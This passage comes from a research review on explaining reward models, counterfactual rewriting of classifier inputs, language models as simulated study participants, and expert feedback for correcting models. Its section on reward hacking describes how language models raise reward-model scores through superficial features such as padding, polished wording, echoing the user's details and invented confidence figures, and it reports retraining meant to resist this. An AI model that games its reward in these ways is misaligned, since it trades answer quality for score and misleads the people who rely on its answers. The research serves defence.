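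He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three reasons for each. With the reward model FsfairX and an explainer built on the small language model Qwen3-4B, 32.33% of reasons passed both tests before the explainer was trained on the reward model's scores, and 48.44% passed afterwards. More than half still failed, even though a change of any size in the predicted direction counts as a pass.

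Part of the improvement probably comes from more accurate descriptions of the two answers, not from better information about the reward model. A separate language model read each reason and picked the answer that fitted it. It picked the higher-scoring answer 74% of the time before this training and 92% afterwards. The procedure discards reasons that do not fit the higher-scoring answer before any editing, so few if any of them can pass. If none of them passed, the success rate among the remaining reasons rose only from about 44% to 53%.

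On the same test, the fixed attributes from Jiang and colleagues passed 21% of the time. This is weak evidence about the original method, because GPT-4o had to guess three relevant attributes for each pair, whereas the original method tries all 15 and identifies which ones matter. A fixed list makes it easier to compare two reward models, while free wording gives a more specific idea of what to change.

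A reason can pass both tests and still be a poor one. In one example, a user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The reward model gave 4.8 to an answer that worked through several steps and arrived at v = 24, and 2.4 to one that just stated v = 4. All three of the explainer's reasons passed, including that the first answer explains the solution step by step. They describe what raised the score, but none mentions that v = 24 is wrong.

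This happens because the feedback comes from the reward model, not people, so the explainer learns to match the reward model, including its errors. As with the robot and the glass mug, a person still has to decide whether the feature should matter.

### Using the reasons against reward hacking

In reward hacking, a language model earns higher scores through features that do not make its answers better. He and colleagues used their explainer to look for such features in 50 pairs of answers per reward model. They kept a reason only if it passed both tests and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with an existing human choice. Another language model, GPT-5.5, then merged and filtered these reasons. For one reward model, this left six features, including padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's own details and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

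GPT-4o added these features to answers that people had already rejected, and a second check removed pairs in which the rejected answer was no longer worse. The reward models then trained on equal numbers of these pairs and ordinary preference pairs, while a control version trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table gives average percentage scores on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

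| Test | Reward model | Before | Ordinary preferences only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RewardHackBench | RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RewardHackBench | Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench | RM-Mistral | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| JudgeBiasBench | Skywork | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

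On RewardHackBench, ordinary preferences alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, except for Skywork, which was the best model to begin with and hardly changed. Scores on a test of general judgement rose or fell by less than two points.

People contributed only the existing choices, which do not show why anyone preferred an answer. Language models decided which features were superficial, and an expert might disagree. For example, a physician would often want an answer to include a well-founded range of uncertainty and would not want a reward model to penalise it, although an invented confidence figure adds nothing.

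### Rewriting a text until the classifier changes its answer

Language models can also write counterfactuals for ordinary text classifiers, but their first attempt often fails to change the classifier's answer. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, which gives the language model feedback after each failure and lets it try again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced the classifier most, or a critique written by the language model itself. iFlip stops at the first success, because further rewriting sometimes changed the answer back.

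Using iFlip with written critiques, the language model Llama 3.3 changed the predicted topic of 90% of news articles, compared with 42% to 64% for three earlier methods. For changes to the premise in natural language inference, iFlip succeeded in 57% of cases, compared with 31% to 40% for the earlier methods.

Three people rated the results for ten news articles on a six-point scale. Average overall satisfaction was 5.13 for iFlip and 2.93 and 2.67 for two of the earlier methods. iFlip also received the highest ratings for how completely its examples explained the classifier's decision and how realistic they were. Three language models acting as judges also ranked iFlip first, by a smaller margin, but reversed the order of the other two methods on all three questions. The gaps between those two were small, and ten articles are too few to settle whether the language models are reliable judges.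 The participants rated the examples but did not use them to correct the classifier.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on counterfactuals written by a small language model and tested them on texts edited by people. For film reviews, adding human edits to the training data raised accuracy from 50.1% to 91.3%. The versions of iFlip that received lists of influential words reached 90% to 91%, but the version that received written critiques, the only one people had rated, reached 72.0%. For natural language inference with edited hypotheses, human edits raised accuracy from 33.9% to 57.0%, while the best version of iFlip reached only 36.9%. One possible reason is that iFlip stops when the classifier's answer changes, even if the correct label has not.

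### Language models as study participants

Simulated teachers for image classifiers only had to judge altered images, but Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, asked whether multimodal models, which accept both text and images, could replace people in whole user studies. They ran adapted versions of five published studies with 14 models. They ranked the explanations by how much they helped people and by how much they helped each model, then compared the rankings rather than the effect sizes, because a model whose scores are all too high can still produce the correct ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the model's ranking matches the human one, and −1 means it is reversed.

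The study most relevant to expert feedback originally involved 70 healthcare professionals, who changed a classifier's training data to make it more accurate. Their dashboard showed statistics about the data, explanations of the classifier, or both. Accuracy improved most with both and least with the explanations alone. When 14 language models replaced the professionals, six ranked the three dashboards in the same order. Another six swapped two neighbouring places, for a correlation of 0.50 with the original order, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus had correlations of −0.50. The average across all 14 was 0.57.

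That agreement is weaker than it seems, because half of all possible orders of three dashboards have a correlation of at least 0.50. Kenny and colleagues point out that the differences between the dashboards were small for people too, so the order could easily change. Some models also misread the information or made poor use of results from their earlier attempts. Newer models were not consistently better stand-ins, since the much older GPT-4o mini matched the professionals' order exactly.

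Agreement was higher elsewhere, averaging 0.76 for explanations meant to persuade people to watch a film and 0.71 for a study of whether explanations teach people to predict outcomes. In the second study, people learned most from counterfactuals, less from causal explanations and least without either, and eight models reproduced this order. The models were tested on invented data because the blood alcohol formula used in the original study was probably in their training data.

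One text-classification task was excluded from the main results because the models solved it so well without help that explanations could add little. This could become a bigger problem as models improve, because testing explanations on a model that already does a task well cannot show which ones would help a person who finds the task hard. Kenny and colleagues recommend tests with language models as a supplement to user studies, for instance to choose which explanations to try with people.

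### Experts and the correction of language models

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which developers retrained a language model or reward model using domain experts' replies to contrasts of this kind. A few studies come close. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), language models wrote altered patient charts to test a system for matching patients to clinical trials, and a clinician checked the charts. The clinician's verdicts were used to correct the evaluation figures.

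Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Paid workers judged most of the pairs, but the questions about vagueness required knowledge of language-processing research, so the researchers judged those themselves. Across all five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases before retraining and 32.5% afterward.

The retraining did not use these human judgements. GPT-4o added the suspect feature to rejected answers, and the reward model learned from every such pair that the answer with the feature was worse. This worked well for vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 percentage points. But people had preferred the versions with lists in roughly 90% of pairs, about as often as the reward models had, and disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% after retraining against lists. With 100 pairs the rise could be due to chance, but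 correcting for lists was still a mistake, because the developers could have learned from the human judgements that lists were not a problem.

Other studies collected richer feedback from people without showing them a model's reasons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators chose between answers under three conditions. Their choices raised a reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the answers, and to 72.1 when they also saw a language model's notes on the task and the qualities a good answer should have. The score reached 74.2 when annotators could check the answers with search engines and other language models. These checking tools seem to have helped most, though the experiment did not test the search engines and the language models separately.

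In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked and say why. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gives a pair of texts that differ mainly in one passage and, unlike an ordinary choice between two answers, comes with a known reason for preferring the new version. Marking and choosing took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for choosing alone.

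A language model trained on the rewrites scored 1634 on the Elo scale, a rating based on direct comparisons, and one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. On the usual version of that scale, a gap this size means people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time. The advantage remained when both methods used the same number of pairs. The study is one of the few comparisons with plain preferences that measured annotators' time, but only four annotators supplied the feedback, and the lead's likely range is 4 to 247 points. CH-Wang and colleagues do not describe the annotators as domain experts, and the model they trained was small.
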